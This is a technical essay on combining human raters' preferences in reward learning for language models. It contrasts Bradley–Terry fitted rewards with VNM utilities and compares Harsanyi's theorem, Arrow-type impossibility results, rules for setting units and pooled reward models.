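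Choice frequencies don't reveal the mismatch. Under the Bradley–Terry model, gaps of 1, 2 and 3 mean that the rater picks the better response 73.1, 88.1 and 95.3 per cent of the time. A rater can choose at exactly these rates and still refuse the gamble. For example, A may contain a dangerous error that is easy to overlook, so the rater often fails to notice that B is better. C may be so much clearer than B that the rater rarely misses the difference. The fitted gap between A and B is then small, even though the rater would hate to end up with A.

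B's reward is a third of the way from A's to C's, which implies that the rater is indifferent between B and a gamble between A and C with a one-third chance of C. The rater is actually indifferent when the chance of C is two-thirds. At any probability between one-third and two-thirds, the gamble has the higher expected reward, but the rater prefers B.

The two scales would match if the rater chose between gambles with the same kind of noise, treating each gamble's expected reward as its reward. The rater would then choose the even gamble over B 62.2 per cent of the time. A developer could test this prediction by offering the rater that choice, but not by collecting more labels on single responses.

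The mismatch also weakens the case for adding rewards. Suppose every rater has VNM utilities of 0, 2 and 3 and fitted rewards of 0, 1 and 3. They all prefer B to the gamble, so ex ante Pareto requires the system to rank B higher. But a weighted sum of their fitted rewards ranks the gamble higher, whatever positive weights the developer chooses.

### When the sizes of the gaps matter

If the developer can choose any response to each prompt, the system should always answer C, because no gamble over responses has a higher expected reward. Any increasing transformation of the final reward leaves C on top. An appendix to *The Sign Estimator* notes that when training has no penalty for drifting from the starting model, any two reward functions that rank the responses in the same order have the same best policies.

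With the penalty, the gaps matter. Write π₀ for the starting policy and leave out the prompt. The developer maximises

Σ_y π(y) r(y) − (1/β) Σ_y π(y) log(π(y)/π₀(y)).

The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far π has moved from π₀. It is never negative, and it is zero only if the two policies are identical. To see why the optimum has the exponential form given earlier, define

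π*(y) = π₀(y) exp(βr(y)) / Z,

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Substituting π* into the objective turns it into

(1/β) log Z − (1/β) Σ_y π(y) log(π(y)/π*(y)).

The first term doesn't depend on π. The sum in the second term is the divergence of π from π*, so the objective is highest when π equals π*.

Suppose the starting model answers A 5 per cent of the time, B 80 per cent and C 15 per cent, and β is 1. With rewards of 0, 1 and 3 for A, B and C, the trained model gives C most often, 58 per cent of the time. With rewards of 0, 2 and 3, it gives B most often, 66 per cent of the time. Changing β can't make the two sets of rewards equivalent. Doubling β for the second set produces the same odds between B and C as the first set, but A's share is then 0.05 per cent, compared with about 1 per cent under the first set.

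A developer can offset a change in the reward's unit by adjusting β. For other changes that preserve the ranking, *The Sign Estimator* gives only a weaker guarantee for penalised training. If the starting policy already gives better responses higher probabilities, the trained policy will too, for any reward function with the right ranking. This guarantee doesn't cover the example, because the starting model gives B a higher probability than C, the better response.

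The gaps between rewards also matter when a model can't give its best answer to every prompt. Suppose two prompts are equally common, and each has possible answers with fitted rewards of 0, 1 and 3. A developer can build a steady model, which gives the middle answer to both prompts, or an uneven model, which gives the best answer to one and the worst to the other. A user who doesn't yet know which prompt they will send is choosing between the middle answer for certain and an even chance of the best or worst. The uneven model has the higher expected reward, 1.5 against 1, but raters whose utilities for the same answers were 0, 2 and 3 would prefer the steady one.

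Whitfill and Slocum make this comparison exact by treating prompts like the uncertain states of the world in decision theory. If a developer's preferences between models obey the VNM axioms, some reward function r(x, y) ranks the models by total expected reward. The developer can keep this ranking only by replacing r(x, y) with a·r(x, y) + b(x), where b can differ between prompts but a must be positive and the same for all of them. Rewards on different prompts therefore need a common unit, just as different people's utilities do when they are added.

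Their impossibility theorem follows from the lack of such a unit in pairwise labels. Suppose two developers agree about the better response to every prompt but disagree about which of two prompts matters more. Only two models are available, and each does better on a different one of these prompts. The developers' labels are identical, so any training procedure must select the same model for both, and one of them would have preferred the other model.

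The gaps between options in each rater's reward matter even to a developer who needs only the ranking of the final reward. Suppose a second rater values A, B and C at 2.5, 1.5 and 0. Adding these values to the first rater's fitted rewards of 0, 1 and 3 gives totals of 2.5, 2.5 and 3, so C wins. Adding them to the first rater's VNM utilities of 0, 2 and 3 gives 2.5, 3.5 and 3, so B wins, although neither rater's ranking has changed. The guarantees in *The Sign Estimator* apply to the population's average utility, after aggregation.

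### How alignment researchers use Harsanyi's theorem

*The Sign Estimator* appeals to the theorem with the added condition that society treats users symmetrically. It acknowledges in a footnote that its utilities concern deterministic outcomes, whereas the theorem concerns lotteries. The paper infers these utilities from noisy choices between single responses, so the theorem cannot support adding them without a further premise. Maximising their sum may still be a sensible goal for other reasons.

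In Pitis's version of the theorem, people rank lotteries, which are the uncertain futures that follow from using a policy in a given state. He objects to starting from preferences over completed sequences of events, because people often judge an outcome partly by what could have happened instead, and such preferences may not obey independence. Raters compare completed responses, so Pitis's premises fit the choice between policies better than they fit the data developers collect.

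Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, derive a weighted sum differently. They consider an AI system that serves two people and should follow a Pareto-optimal policy, meaning that no other policy is better for one person without being worse for the other. The system may also choose between policies at random. Choosing between two policies with equal probability gives each person the average of their expected utilities under the two. If we plot both people's expected utilities under every possible policy, the points therefore fill a convex region. A straight line can touch any point on the region's outer edge without cutting into the region, and the slope of that line gives the weights. Every Pareto-optimal policy therefore maximises some weighted sum of expected utilities. The system's own ranking need not be assumed to obey the VNM axioms, but the averaging step requires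 each person's numbers to be VNM utilities.

Critch and Russell focus on people with different beliefs. In their example, a robot divides a cake between Alice and Bob, who each value a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Alice is 90 per cent sure the cake will be red, and Bob is 90 per cent sure it will be green. If the robot gives a red cake to Alice and a green one to Bob, each expects 27, more than the 20 they would get from sharing. A robot that looks at the cake and then maximises a sum with fixed weights can't follow this policy. Critch and Russell prove that the weights have to shift over time towards the person who better predicted what the robot observes. If the two people have the same beliefs, the weights stay fixed, as in Harsanyi's result.

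The example depends on how Alice and Bob feel about gambles. If they value half a cake at 20, they are indifferent between half a cake and a two-thirds chance of a whole one. If they valued half a cake at 28 instead, both would rather share than take what they see as a 90 per cent chance of the whole cake. The robot couldn't distinguish these cases if it knew only that both prefer more cake to less.

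*Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applies the theorem to coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), a proposal for an AI system that acts on what people would want if they knew more and thought more clearly. The post argues that a system that does not maximise a weighted sum of people's VNM utilities risks making a choice that everyone considers worse. It also warns against equating twice as much VNM utility with twice as much goodness, a distinction close to Sen's. The main argument counts against summing fitted rewards too, because the sum can favour a gamble that every rater rejects.

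One commenter on the post imagines two agents who will fight for control of the universe unless they cooperate, each with a 30 per cent chance of winning. One wants paperclips and the other wants staples. Both would gain from a system that tosses a fair coin between the two outcomes, but one of them would lose if the system picked an outcome without a toss. A system that prefers the toss to both outcomes violates independence, as in Diamond's example, but here the toss is needed to give both agents an incentive to cooperate. Another commenter suggests that the agents could use coin tosses to settle which system to build, so that the system obeys the VNM axioms.

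*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Tan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that a rational agent doesn't have to obey expected utility theory, and that a sum of the preferences people express may not reflect their welfare or what is morally acceptable. It also argues that developers mistake judgements about a particular norm for all-things-considered preferences. A rater told to choose the less harmful response, for example, reports only which response better fits that instruction. The paper proposes instead that the people affected agree on standards for each role an AI system plays.

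Harsanyi's theorem requires each person's ranking of lotteries to obey the VNM axioms, so it doesn't justify the sum if only the system obeys them. If a rater has no settled view about a gamble between a helpful answer and a harmful one, they have no VNM utilities to add.

### Measuring strength of preference directly

A developer who wants VNM utilities could give raters von Neumann and Morgenstern's choice by asking them to choose between a model that always answers B and one that answers C with probability p and A otherwise. If she sets p at the middle of the remaining range of possible values for B each time, every answer halves that range. For the rater whose true value for B is two-thirds of the way from A to C, five consistent answers place it between 0.66 and 0.69.

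Asking raters to choose between lotteries is the only common method that yields VNM utilities by definition, and it does so only if the answers obey the axioms. Tan and colleagues cite psychological evidence that people misjudge high and low probabilities and give extra weight to losses. A rater's answers would reflect these habits as well as the value of the responses. The question is also ambiguous, because a rater might imagine one user taking a risk or many users receiving unequal answers, and might object to only one of these. Whitfill and Slocum mention lottery choices as a subject for future work.

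The paper's own data are the amounts that labelers said they would pay for the better response. These payments were hypothetical, and some judgements used a reference improvement, worth 1, as the unit instead of money. Agreement was about 67 per cent on a small set of examples that more than one labeler judged.

To train on these amounts, Whitfill and Slocum used the formula for the penalised optimum in reverse. Rearranged, it reads

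r(y) = (1/β) log(π*(y)/π₀(y)) + constant,

so the developer can read the rewards off the language model's probabilities. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a standard method, fits these rewards to plain choices using the Bradley–Terry model. Whitfill and Slocum's version fits the differences between them to the stated amounts by minimising squared error.

In their first experiment, two models differed on only three prompts, so a labeler could judge which model was better overall. The researchers then trained a mixture of the two and checked whether training put more weight on the model the labeler preferred. Across 401 cases, training on amounts succeeded 90.3 per cent of the time and training on plain choices 83.3 per cent. The methods disagreed in 48 cases, where training on amounts succeeded 44 times and training on plain choices 16 times, with ties counted as successes for both. Excluding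 the 12 ties that these figures imply, training on amounts succeeded 32 times and training on plain choices 4 times.

This is fairly strong evidence that the amounts help with trade-offs between prompts. It is also the closest thing in the study to a test of gambles, because choosing a model resembles betting on which prompt will arrive. But the labelers could see all three prompts, so they may have added up the improvements without thinking about risk.

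The researchers also ran a simulation that took another reward model's scores as the truth. Training on the exact gaps between these scores produced a mean reward about 50 per cent higher than training on plain choices. The simulated gaps had no noise, so human judgements would probably help less. With their own labelers' data, the results were mixed:

| Test | Trained on plain choices | Trained on amounts |
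|---|---|---|
| Favours the response the labeler preferred | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Same test, weighted by the amount | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Same test, differences of substance only | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Same test, differences of style only | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Wins against GPT-4 on the Arena-Hard benchmark | 3.8% | 5.9% |

The model trained on amounts did better where the labelers thought more was at stake, and worse on style. This fits the theory, but the paper gives no margins of error, and the results vary greatly with the strength of the penalty. With a penalty a tenth as strong, the model trained on amounts favoured the preferred response 65 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for the other model. With a penalty two and a half times as strong, both models favoured it 34 per cent of the time, which is below chance.

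Amounts of money form a cardinal scale, but not necessarily the VNM scale. Suppose a rater would pay up to 1 dollar to get B instead of A and up to 3 dollars to get C instead of A. If each dollar is worth the same to the rater whichever response they get, the money scale gives A, B and C the values 0, 1 and 3. The rater's VNM utilities may still be a curved function of these values, such as 0, 2 and 3. The two scales match only if the rater is risk-neutral about money. Whitfill and Slocum prove that, with enough data, training on dollar amounts always selects the developer's preferred model, but the proof relies on this risk neutrality, which they assume by treating money as an additive part of the developer's utility.

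Response times may also indicate how strong a preference is. A rater who chooses at once probably sees a bigger difference than one who hesitates, so even a single timed label carries some information about the size of the difference. But converting times into utilities requires assuming a curve that relates the two, much as choice frequencies require a link function. The result would again measure how easily the rater tells two responses apart, not the rater's attitude to gambles. It would also depend on the length of the text and the rater's pace. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that the median times of 15 experts scoring Chinese paintings ranged from 12 to 46 seconds per painting.

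Zhao and colleagues compared scores with pairwise choices using 150 paintings in three categories, with five experts for each category. The experts scored every painting from 1 to 5 on five qualities, such as composition and brush technique, and after a two-day break they compared pairs of the same paintings. On a measure of agreement from 0 to 1, the rankings from the comparisons reached 0.795 and those from the scores 0.697. However, the comparisons took about 108 hours of the experts' time, compared with 7 for the scores.

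A rater's score is a judgment of how good something seems, so at best, equal differences in score reflect differences in goodness that seem equal to the rater. Scores would then be like the strength-of-preference scale in Mongin's proposal, which matches VNM utility only if his connecting axiom holds. Whitfill and Slocum doubt that ratings meet even this standard, because nothing ensures that a 5 is five times as good as a 1. A developer who averages scores must also assume that a 5 and a 1 together are as good as two 3s, which a rater can deny without changing any score.

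Zhao and colleagues combined the two kinds of data. They estimated each painting's quality from the comparisons, then converted it to the 1–5 scale with an S-shaped curve fitted to paintings whose scores the experts largely agreed on. This makes the numbers easier to interpret, but it also changes the relative sizes of the gaps between paintings. For example, one such curve turns qualities of 0, 1 and 3 into scores of about 1.5, 3.0 and 4.9. The middle painting moves from 33 to 44 per cent of the way between the lowest and the highest, even though the experts' judgments have not changed.

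The experts also used the scale differently, even though they had all seen reference paintings for each score. Their mean scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65, and the share of their scores that were 1 or 5 ranged from 10 to 81 per cent. Some of this spread may come from the paintings, since each panel scored a different category. If a developer added up the raw scores, an expert who gave mostly 1s and 5s would usually influence the total more than one who stayed near the middle, even if the first expert didn't care more.

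## Putting different raters' rewards on a common unit

Asking the art experts to choose between gambles wouldn't show which of them cared more about the paintings either. Even if a developer measured every rater's VNM utilities without error, each rater's utilities would have their own unit. These units act as weights when the utilities are added in a weighted sum, while the zero points don't affect how the sum ranks the options.

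### How noise becomes a weight

A developer who fits reward models to pairwise choices sets the units without deciding on them. To see how, assume for now that a common unit exists, and let uᵢ be rater i's utilities in that unit. Let τᵢ be the rater's noise scale, which measures how large a utility difference must be before the rater chooses consistently. If the noise has the shape that the Bradley–Terry model assumes, then

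P(A over B) = σ((uᵢ(A) − uᵢ(B)) / τᵢ).

The fitted model has no τᵢ in it, so with enough labels the fitted reward gap becomes

rᵢ(A) − rᵢ(B) = (uᵢ(A) − uᵢ(B)) / τᵢ.

An equal-weight sum of fitted rewards therefore ranks responses by Σᵢ uᵢ/τᵢ. A rater with half the noise gets twice the weight.

This can change the winner with only two raters. Rater 1 favours A by 1, and rater 2 favours B by 0.8 but has half the noise:

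| | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Sum favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility gap | 1 towards A | 0.8 towards B | A, by 0.2 |
| Noise scale | 1 | 0.5 | |
| Fitted reward gap | 1 towards A | 1.6 towards B | B, by 0.6 |

Rater 1 chooses A 73.1 per cent of the time, and rater 2 chooses B 83.2 per cent of the time. More labels only make the developer more certain of the fitted gaps, and so of the wrong answer.

The developer could easily correct the sum if they knew the noise scales, but they can't infer them from the choices. If rater 2's utility gap were 1.6 and the noise scale were 1, the labels would look the same and B would be the right answer. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) reaches the same conclusion about raters whose attention varies. When their attention is unknown, comparisons identify only the product of attention and the difference in reward, and no estimation method can separate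 the two.

Some models do estimate a consistency for each rater. *Finding the Signal in the Spam* (2026) gives each worker a number from −1 to 1, where 1 means the worker follows the Bradley–Terry model, 0 means they answer at random and −1 means they answer against the true rewards. The method can compare workers because it assumes that they all share one set of rewards. Even then, the data don't determine a common scale, so the researchers have to set it by convention. Such a model would have to treat one of the two raters above as an adversary, because it has no other way to explain their consistent disagreement.

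Giving consistent raters more influence can also be deliberate. *Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026) uses several models that do this to estimate one shared score for each item. That makes sense if the raters are judging a matter of fact, since a rater who keeps changing their mind about whether a dose is safe provides weak evidence about the dose.

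*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes this use of raters as evidence from two others. Raters may extend the designers' own judgement, or they may have authority of their own as representatives of a wider population. Consistency is a poor reason to give a representative more say, because weighting by consistency would reduce the influence of people who find a question difficult or are reading in a second language, even if they care about the answer as much as anyone else.

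### Why cardinal scales alone do not escape Arrow's theorem

Sen's 1970 extension of Arrow's impossibility theorem shows that a developer can't avoid the problem by using only the information in each rater's own cardinal scale. It keeps Arrow's conditions and adds that the group's ranking must stay the same when we multiply each rater's utilities by any positive number aᵢ and add any constant bᵢ, chosen separately for each rater.

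The proof relies on one of Arrow's conditions, which requires the group's ranking of responses A and B to depend only on how the raters evaluate A and B. Suppose a rater gives them 0.9 and 0.2. A positive affine transformation can turn these into any other two numbers in the same order, such as 100 and 99. The group's ranking of A and B can therefore depend on which one the rater prefers, but not on the size of the gap. A cardinal scale contains more information than a ranking only when we compare one gap with another, which takes at least three responses. Arrow's condition allows only two at a time, so the group's ranking can use only the raters' rankings, and his original theorem applies.

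Ehud Kalai and David Schmeidler proved a related result in 1977. In their version, the group's preference must also be cardinal, so a rule has to produce something like a utility function for the group. The only rules that meet their conditions still make one person a dictator.

Peitler and Schlag (2024), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, give a version for VNM preferences that is closer to Harsanyi's premises. They show that no rule can meet all of these requirements:

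- The overall ranking of lotteries obeys the VNM axioms.
- It respects ex ante Pareto.
- It stays the same if people exchange preferences with one another.
- It doesn't depend on anyone's preferences about options that are unavailable.
- Removing an available option doesn't change the ranking of the others.

These impossibility results are consistent with Harsanyi's theorem. The theorem concerns a single set of individual preferences and an observer who already has a ranking, whereas the results concern a rule that must produce a ranking for any preferences people might have.

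### One rule for a changing pool of raters

A developer needs a more general rule, one that still applies when raters are replaced or change their minds and the developer refits the reward models. Harsanyi's theorem applies to each pool of raters separately, so it doesn't limit how the weights change from one pool to the next. A rater's weight could go from 1 in June to 5 in July after a small change in preferences, and both months' rankings could still satisfy every premise of the theorem. Sen objected that a sum whose weights depend on the utilities is not a utilitarian rule.

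Mongin addressed this in 1994 by extending the theorem to many preference profiles, where a profile lists everyone's preferences. The rule must then assign an overall ranking to every profile of utility functions. d'Aspremont and Mongin later proved a version that keeps people's preferences fixed but allows any VNM utilities that represent them. Besides the VNM axioms for individuals and the observer, they assume that the rule's ranking of two responses depends only on the utilities those responses give the raters. If A gives two raters utilities of 1 and 0 in June, while B gives them 0 and 0.8, the rule must rank A and B the same way as any two responses that produce those numbers in July.

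They also assume that any three lists of utilities can occur. It follows that the same weights apply to every profile of utility functions and are unique up to a common factor. Strict Pareto makes the weights positive. Adding anonymity, which requires the observer to be indifferent when people swap utility numbers, makes them equal. The theorem holds the number of people fixed, but a developer who accepts anonymity can use the unweighted sum for a pool of any size.

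Unit comparability follows from these premises because, as shown above, it is equivalent to the observer's independence axiom. D'Aspremont and Mongin also prove that, for VNM utilities, unit comparability is equivalent to a more intuitive requirement, that the overall ranking stay the same whenever a change to the utilities preserves every comparison between one person's gain or loss and another's.

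However, the theorem doesn't specify how to make those comparisons. Doubling rater 2's utilities leaves rater 2's preferences unchanged, but it may change how the rule ranks the responses. Sen's condition forbids such a change in ranking, and the theorem's positive result depends on allowing it. A wins if the developer applies anonymity to the two raters' utilities, but B wins if she applies it to their fitted rewards. d'Aspremont and Mongin acknowledge the objection that unit comparability is necessary for comparing people's gains but may not be sufficient. The condition in *The Sign Estimator* that society treats users symmetrically has the same gap, because its effect depends on which units are chosen.

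### Four units and three winners

Several rules for choosing units are in use or have defenders. To compare them, give the two raters two more responses, C and D. Rater 1 has fitted rewards of 1, 0, 0.5 and 0.5 for A, B, C and D, and rater 2 has 0, 1.6, 0.9 and 0. The totals are as follows:

| How the developer sets the units | A | B | C | D | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal noise: add the fitted rewards | 1 | 1.6 | 1.4 | 0.5 | B |
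| Equal range: divide by best minus worst | 1 | 1 | 1.06 | 0.5 | C |
| Equal variance: divide by standard deviation | 2.83 | 2.38 | 2.75 | 1.41 | A |
| Open weights: 1 for rater 1, 0.5 for rater 2 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.95 | 0.5 | A |

All four rules add the same two sets of rewards and differ only in the weight they give rater 2 relative to rater 1. If rater 1's weight is 1, A wins when rater 2's weight is below 0.56, C wins when it is between 0.56 and 0.71, and B wins when it is above 0.71.

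**Equal noise** assumes that a given difference in utility makes everyone equally consistent. Its advantage is that adding another response to the list doesn't change the fitted gap between A and B, at least if the developer fits a separate number to each response. But raters can gain influence just by choosing more consistently. If rater 1 decided to choose A over B 95 per cent of the time instead of 73.1 per cent, their fitted gap would rise from 1 to 2.94, and A would beat B. Someone who follows a crude rule, such as always choosing the shorter response, would have even more influence, limited only by the penalty on large rewards.

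**Equal range** rescales each rater's rewards so that their worst response gets 0 and their best gets 1. Economists call adding up utilities scaled this way relative utilitarianism, and Amrita Dhillon and Jean-François Mertens gave an axiomatic defence of it in 1999. This scaling assumes that moving from the worst response to the best matters equally to every rater. A rater who sees only small differences of style therefore counts as much as one who sees a dangerous error.

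Dividing a rater's fitted rewards by their range removes the noise scale, because τᵢ scales every gap between those rewards by the same factor. Rater 2's values become 0, 1, 0.56 and 0 no matter how consistent that rater is. But the range is the gap between the rater's best and worst responses, and that gap is often too large to measure well from choice frequencies.

The choice of responses can also distort the result. If we add a response E that rater 1 hates, with a reward of −1, and that rater 2 rates the same as A, rater 1's range doubles. The gaps between rater 1's other rewards then count for half as much. The totals for A, B and C become 1, 1.5 and 1.31, and B wins. Someone who wanted B to win could therefore add E to the list, even though nobody would choose E.

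Scaling each rater's rewards to **equal variance** assumes that a typical difference between responses matters equally to everyone. This also removes the noise scale, but the scaling depends on every response on the list. If we remove D, C wins instead of A, although neither rater prefers D to A.

Equal variance also favours raters who single out one response. Suppose a rater likes one of 100 responses and is indifferent among the other 99. After the division, that response is about 10 units above the rest. A rater who likes half of the responses and dislikes the other half gets a gap of only 2 units between the halves.

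*Two is better than one* uses equal variance for its two automatic signals, calculating the standard deviation separately for each prompt from the group of answers the language model has just produced. If a developer did the same with raters, their weights would change during training as the model's answers changed. If the answers became more alike, a rater's standard deviation would shrink, and dividing by it would magnify the small differences that remained. This method would also remove the common unit between prompts that is needed to decide which prompts matter more. A rater would have as much influence on a prompt where all the answers seemed nearly the same as on one where some were dangerous. The developer could avoid this last problem by using one standard deviation per rater for all prompts.

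**Stating the weights openly** makes the comparison between raters explicit. The weight of 0.5 in the table would be right if the developer had independent reasons to think that rater 2's noise scale was half of rater 1's. It could also express a moral judgement, which the aggregation theorem permits because it does not fix the weights. However, a developer could try out weights until her favourite response wins. Publishing the weights and units before calculating the totals would make this harder.

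### Which responses should set the range

Peitler and Schlag defend two forms of relative utilitarianism, which differ in the options they use to set each person's range. They explain the difference with an example from Pearce (2021) about five children in a kindergarten. Under option x, four of the children get 1,001 toys each and the fifth dies. Under option y, the four get 1,000 toys each and a treatment cures the fifth.

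If we set each child's range using only x and y, the child's preferred option gets 1 and the other gets 0, so x wins by four to one. If we also include conceivable options in which one of the first four children dies instead, the range for each of those four runs from death to 1,001 toys, and the difference between 1,000 and 1,001 toys is close to 0. The fifth child's difference between x and y remains large, so y wins.

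Menu-contingent utilitarianism sets the ranges from the available options, and setting-contingent utilitarianism sets them from all possible options. Each weakens one of the last two requirements in Peitler and Schlag's impossibility result. Under the menu version, the ranking still doesn't depend on preferences about unavailable options, but removing an available option may change the ranking of the rest, though only if the removed option is not "comparable" to them. An option is comparable if each person considers it exactly as good as some lottery over the other options, and the lottery can differ from person to person.

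In the earlier case, D is comparable to A, B and C, but E is not, because rater 1 considers E worse than any lottery over the other responses. Under the menu version, E may therefore affect the result but D may not. Equal variance fails this test because removing D changes the winner.

In the setting version, by contrast, removing an available option never changes the ranking of the others, but preferences about unavailable options can affect that ranking. According to Peitler and Schlag, this version is the rule that Dhillon and Mertens defended with different axioms. Both versions use equal weights, and in both the axioms imply the rule if there are at least 2n + 4 possible options for n people. With fewer than 2n + 1, other rules also satisfy the axioms.

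Peitler and Schlag recommend the menu version for bargaining and the setting version for public policy. They warn that a planner who can choose the context for each decision can justify almost any result. A developer is tempted to do the same when choosing which candidate responses to include. Setting the range from every possible response would make it harder to manipulate. But the worst possible responses are probably unlike anything in the training data, so the bottom of the range would be mostly guesswork.

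### Equal weights and sums of money

Money can serve as a common unit because a dollar is the same amount for everyone, but choosing it can change which option is better. Peitler and Schlag show this with a firm that sells to students and adults. The firm can charge students 20 dollars and adults 35, or charge everyone 30. Measured in dollars, consumers' total benefit is higher with the single price (82,500) than with separate prices (71,250). If we instead scale each person's benefit by its range over all possible prices, moving to the single price lowers a student's benefit from 0.25 to about 0.06 and raises an adult's from 0.25 to about 0.33. Separate prices then give the higher total if there are equal numbers of students and adults.

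*Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis* (Echenique and Valenzuela-Stookey, 2024) discusses two ways economists average the effects of a price change. One averages consumers' utilities, and the other averages the amounts of money that would leave each consumer as well off as before. For each consumer, the utility and the money amount give the same ranking of prices, so both averages are utilitarian sums of the kind Harsanyi's theorem describes, but they can recommend different policies.

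Echenique and Valenzuela-Stookey argue that data on purchases can't determine the average utility without assumptions about how one person's utility compares with another's. The same is true of fitted rewards. Giving every rater a weight of 1 is itself such an assumption, because it treats one unit of reward as meaning the same for each of them. Averaging amounts of money also compares people, and Echenique and Valenzuela-Stookey cite Backus and colleagues (2024), who argue that it favours those with high incomes. Giving all labelers the same hypothetical budget, as Whitfill and Slocum did, reduces this problem but assumes that the whole budget is worth the same to everyone.

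Echenique and Valenzuela-Stookey regard the need to compare cardinal utilities as a central limitation of Harsanyi's theorem as a basis for measuring welfare. They propose using the median amount of money instead of the average, which avoids these comparisons. However, a ranking based on the median violates Harsanyi's Pareto condition.

### Averaging individual reward models in practice

Park and colleagues propose averaging individual reward models, using the equal-noise unit. They allow labelers to have different rewards but assume that the same function turns reward differences into choice probabilities for all of them, so any difference in how consistently labelers choose ends up in the rewards. They prove that the trained policy gets closer to the policy that scores best on this average as each labeler provides more data, so more data would not correct the units.

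They also assume that every labeler's rewards lie between −R and R, with the same R for everyone. This limits each labeler's influence but doesn't give all labelers equal influence. If R is 10, one labeler's rewards could run from −10 to 10 and another's from −0.1 to 0.1.

A similar assumption about bounds appears in their theorem on a different kind of feedback, in which each labeler assigns probabilities to the possible answers. The theorem relates combining these probabilities to combining rewards. It uses the Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry to more than two answers. If labeler i's reward for answer a is rᵢ(a), the probability is

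Pᵢ(a) = exp(rᵢ(a)) / Zᵢ,

where Zᵢ makes the labeler's probabilities add up to 1. Multiplying the N labelers' probabilities for an answer and taking the Nth root gives the exponential of their average reward, divided by a number that is the same for every answer. Rescaling the results to add up to 1 removes that number. So averaging rewards is equivalent to taking this geometric mean of probabilities, whatever zero points the labelers have.

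For the other rules in their family, Zᵢ doesn't cancel and acts as a weight. The theorem covers these rules by assuming that all labelers share a common lower bound on their rewards. If this means only that everyone's lowest reward is the same, it isn't enough to make combining probabilities equivalent to combining rewards. Suppose one labeler gives two answers rewards of 0 and 1, and another gives them 0 and 3. When Park and colleagues' parameter α is 1, combining the probabilities gives the second answer 84 per cent, and combining the rewards gives it 92 per cent. The two methods would agree if the labelers had the same Zᵢ. A common lower bound also doesn't establish a common unit, because tripling a labeler's rewards leaves a lowest reward of 0 unchanged.

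Zhong and colleagues considered a rule that needs no common unit. Following John Nash's theory of bargaining, it subtracts each rater's lowest reward from all of that rater's rewards, then multiplies the results across raters for each response. In the case with responses A to D, C gets 0.5 × 0.9, or 0.45, and every other response gets 0. Changing a rater's unit multiplies all the products by the same number, so C still wins. But multiplying utilities conflicts with either independence or ex ante Pareto, as we have seen. The winner also depends on which responses are on the list. Adding E lowers rater 1's minimum to −1, and B then beats C by 1.6 to 1.35.

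Park and colleagues' experiments don't test sums across raters. In one, they trained individual reward models for the five workers who had compared the most summaries of Reddit posts, using 5,373 comparisons from each. They measured how often a model gave the higher reward to the summary that the worker chose, a measure that doesn't depend on the rewards' units. With Llama 3 8B, fitting rewards to individuals or to two clusters of workers while also adapting part of the language model did significantly better than the standard method. In the other experiment, they combined rewards for a summary's accuracy, coverage and coherence, rather than rewards from different raters, and reported examples of the resulting summaries.

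*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* lists later work on individual rewards by Wang and colleagues (2025), Lee and colleagues (2026) and Zhong and colleagues (2026). It also notes that raters may differ in attention and consistency as well as in values. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) gives each annotator separate utilities but assumes one noise scale for all of them, as Park and colleagues in effect do. *PEBS* corrects for differences in how raters use a scale from 0 to 100, but it needs scores, which pairwise choices don't provide.

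Raters who know how a developer combines their answers may also exaggerate. Park and colleagues illustrate this with a rule that takes the lowest probability any rater gives to each answer and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose one rater gives the first answer 60 per cent and all the others give it 20 per cent. If everyone is honest, the combined figure is 33 per cent, but the rater who favors that answer can raise it to 60 by claiming 87 per cent. Averaging rewards makes this harder but not impossible. With ten raters, the same rater would have to claim more than 99.9999 per cent to get the same result, and a common bound on rewards could rule out such an extreme claim.

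Park and colleagues suggest charging labelers for the effect of their reports on everyone else, and prove that with suitable charges no labeler can gain by lying. In the proof, they measure a labeler's loss by the distance between the combined probabilities and the labeler's true opinion, then add the charge to that distance. This assumes that a given distance is worth the same charge to every labeler, and the labelers' answers can't establish that common unit either.

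## What a single reward model fitted to pooled comparisons averages

Most developers put all their raters' labels into one dataset and fit a single reward model to it, so they never choose units for each rater's utilities. Because the model must give each response one number even where raters disagree, it combines their preferences whether or not the developer has decided how. Harsanyi's theorem supports a sum of utilities with fixed positive weights, but pooling generally doesn't produce such a sum.

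### A ranking by win rate

Suppose a developer draws pairs of responses to one prompt at random, with q(z) the probability of drawing response z, and shows each pair to a random rater. Let P(y, z) be the probability that the rater chooses y over z. The Borda score of y is its chance of beating a randomly drawn alternative,

Borda(y) = Σ_z q(z) P(y, z),

where a comparison of y with itself counts as half a win. The name comes from Jean-Charles de Borda, who put forward a voting rule of this kind in the eighteenth century.

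Assume unlimited labels, and let the model give every response its own reward, with no features connecting them. As we saw for a single rater, the average Bradley–Terry loss on one pair has the slope σ(d) − p, where d is the reward gap and p is the true probability. Raising r(y) changes the gap between y and every other response at once, so the total loss changes at the rate

q(y) Σ_z q(z)[σ(r(y) − r(z)) − P(y, z)].

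At the best fit this rate is zero for every response, which gives

Borda(y) = Σ_z q(z) σ(r(y) − r(z)).

The right side is the win rate that the fitted model predicts for y. The model can be wrong about particular pairs, but its prediction of each response's overall win rate is exactly right. The right side is also the same increasing function of r(y) for every response, so one response has a higher fitted reward than another exactly when it has a higher Borda score.

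This is the proof that Halpern and colleagues give. They trace the last equation to a 1929 article on tournament results by the mathematician Ernst Zermelo. Bradley, Terry and others rediscovered it, but they all assumed that the choices followed a Bradley–Terry model. Anderson and colleagues dropped that assumption in 2009. In *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023), Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell applied the result to reward models. They treat a rater's identity as "hidden context", information that affects the labels but that the model never receives.

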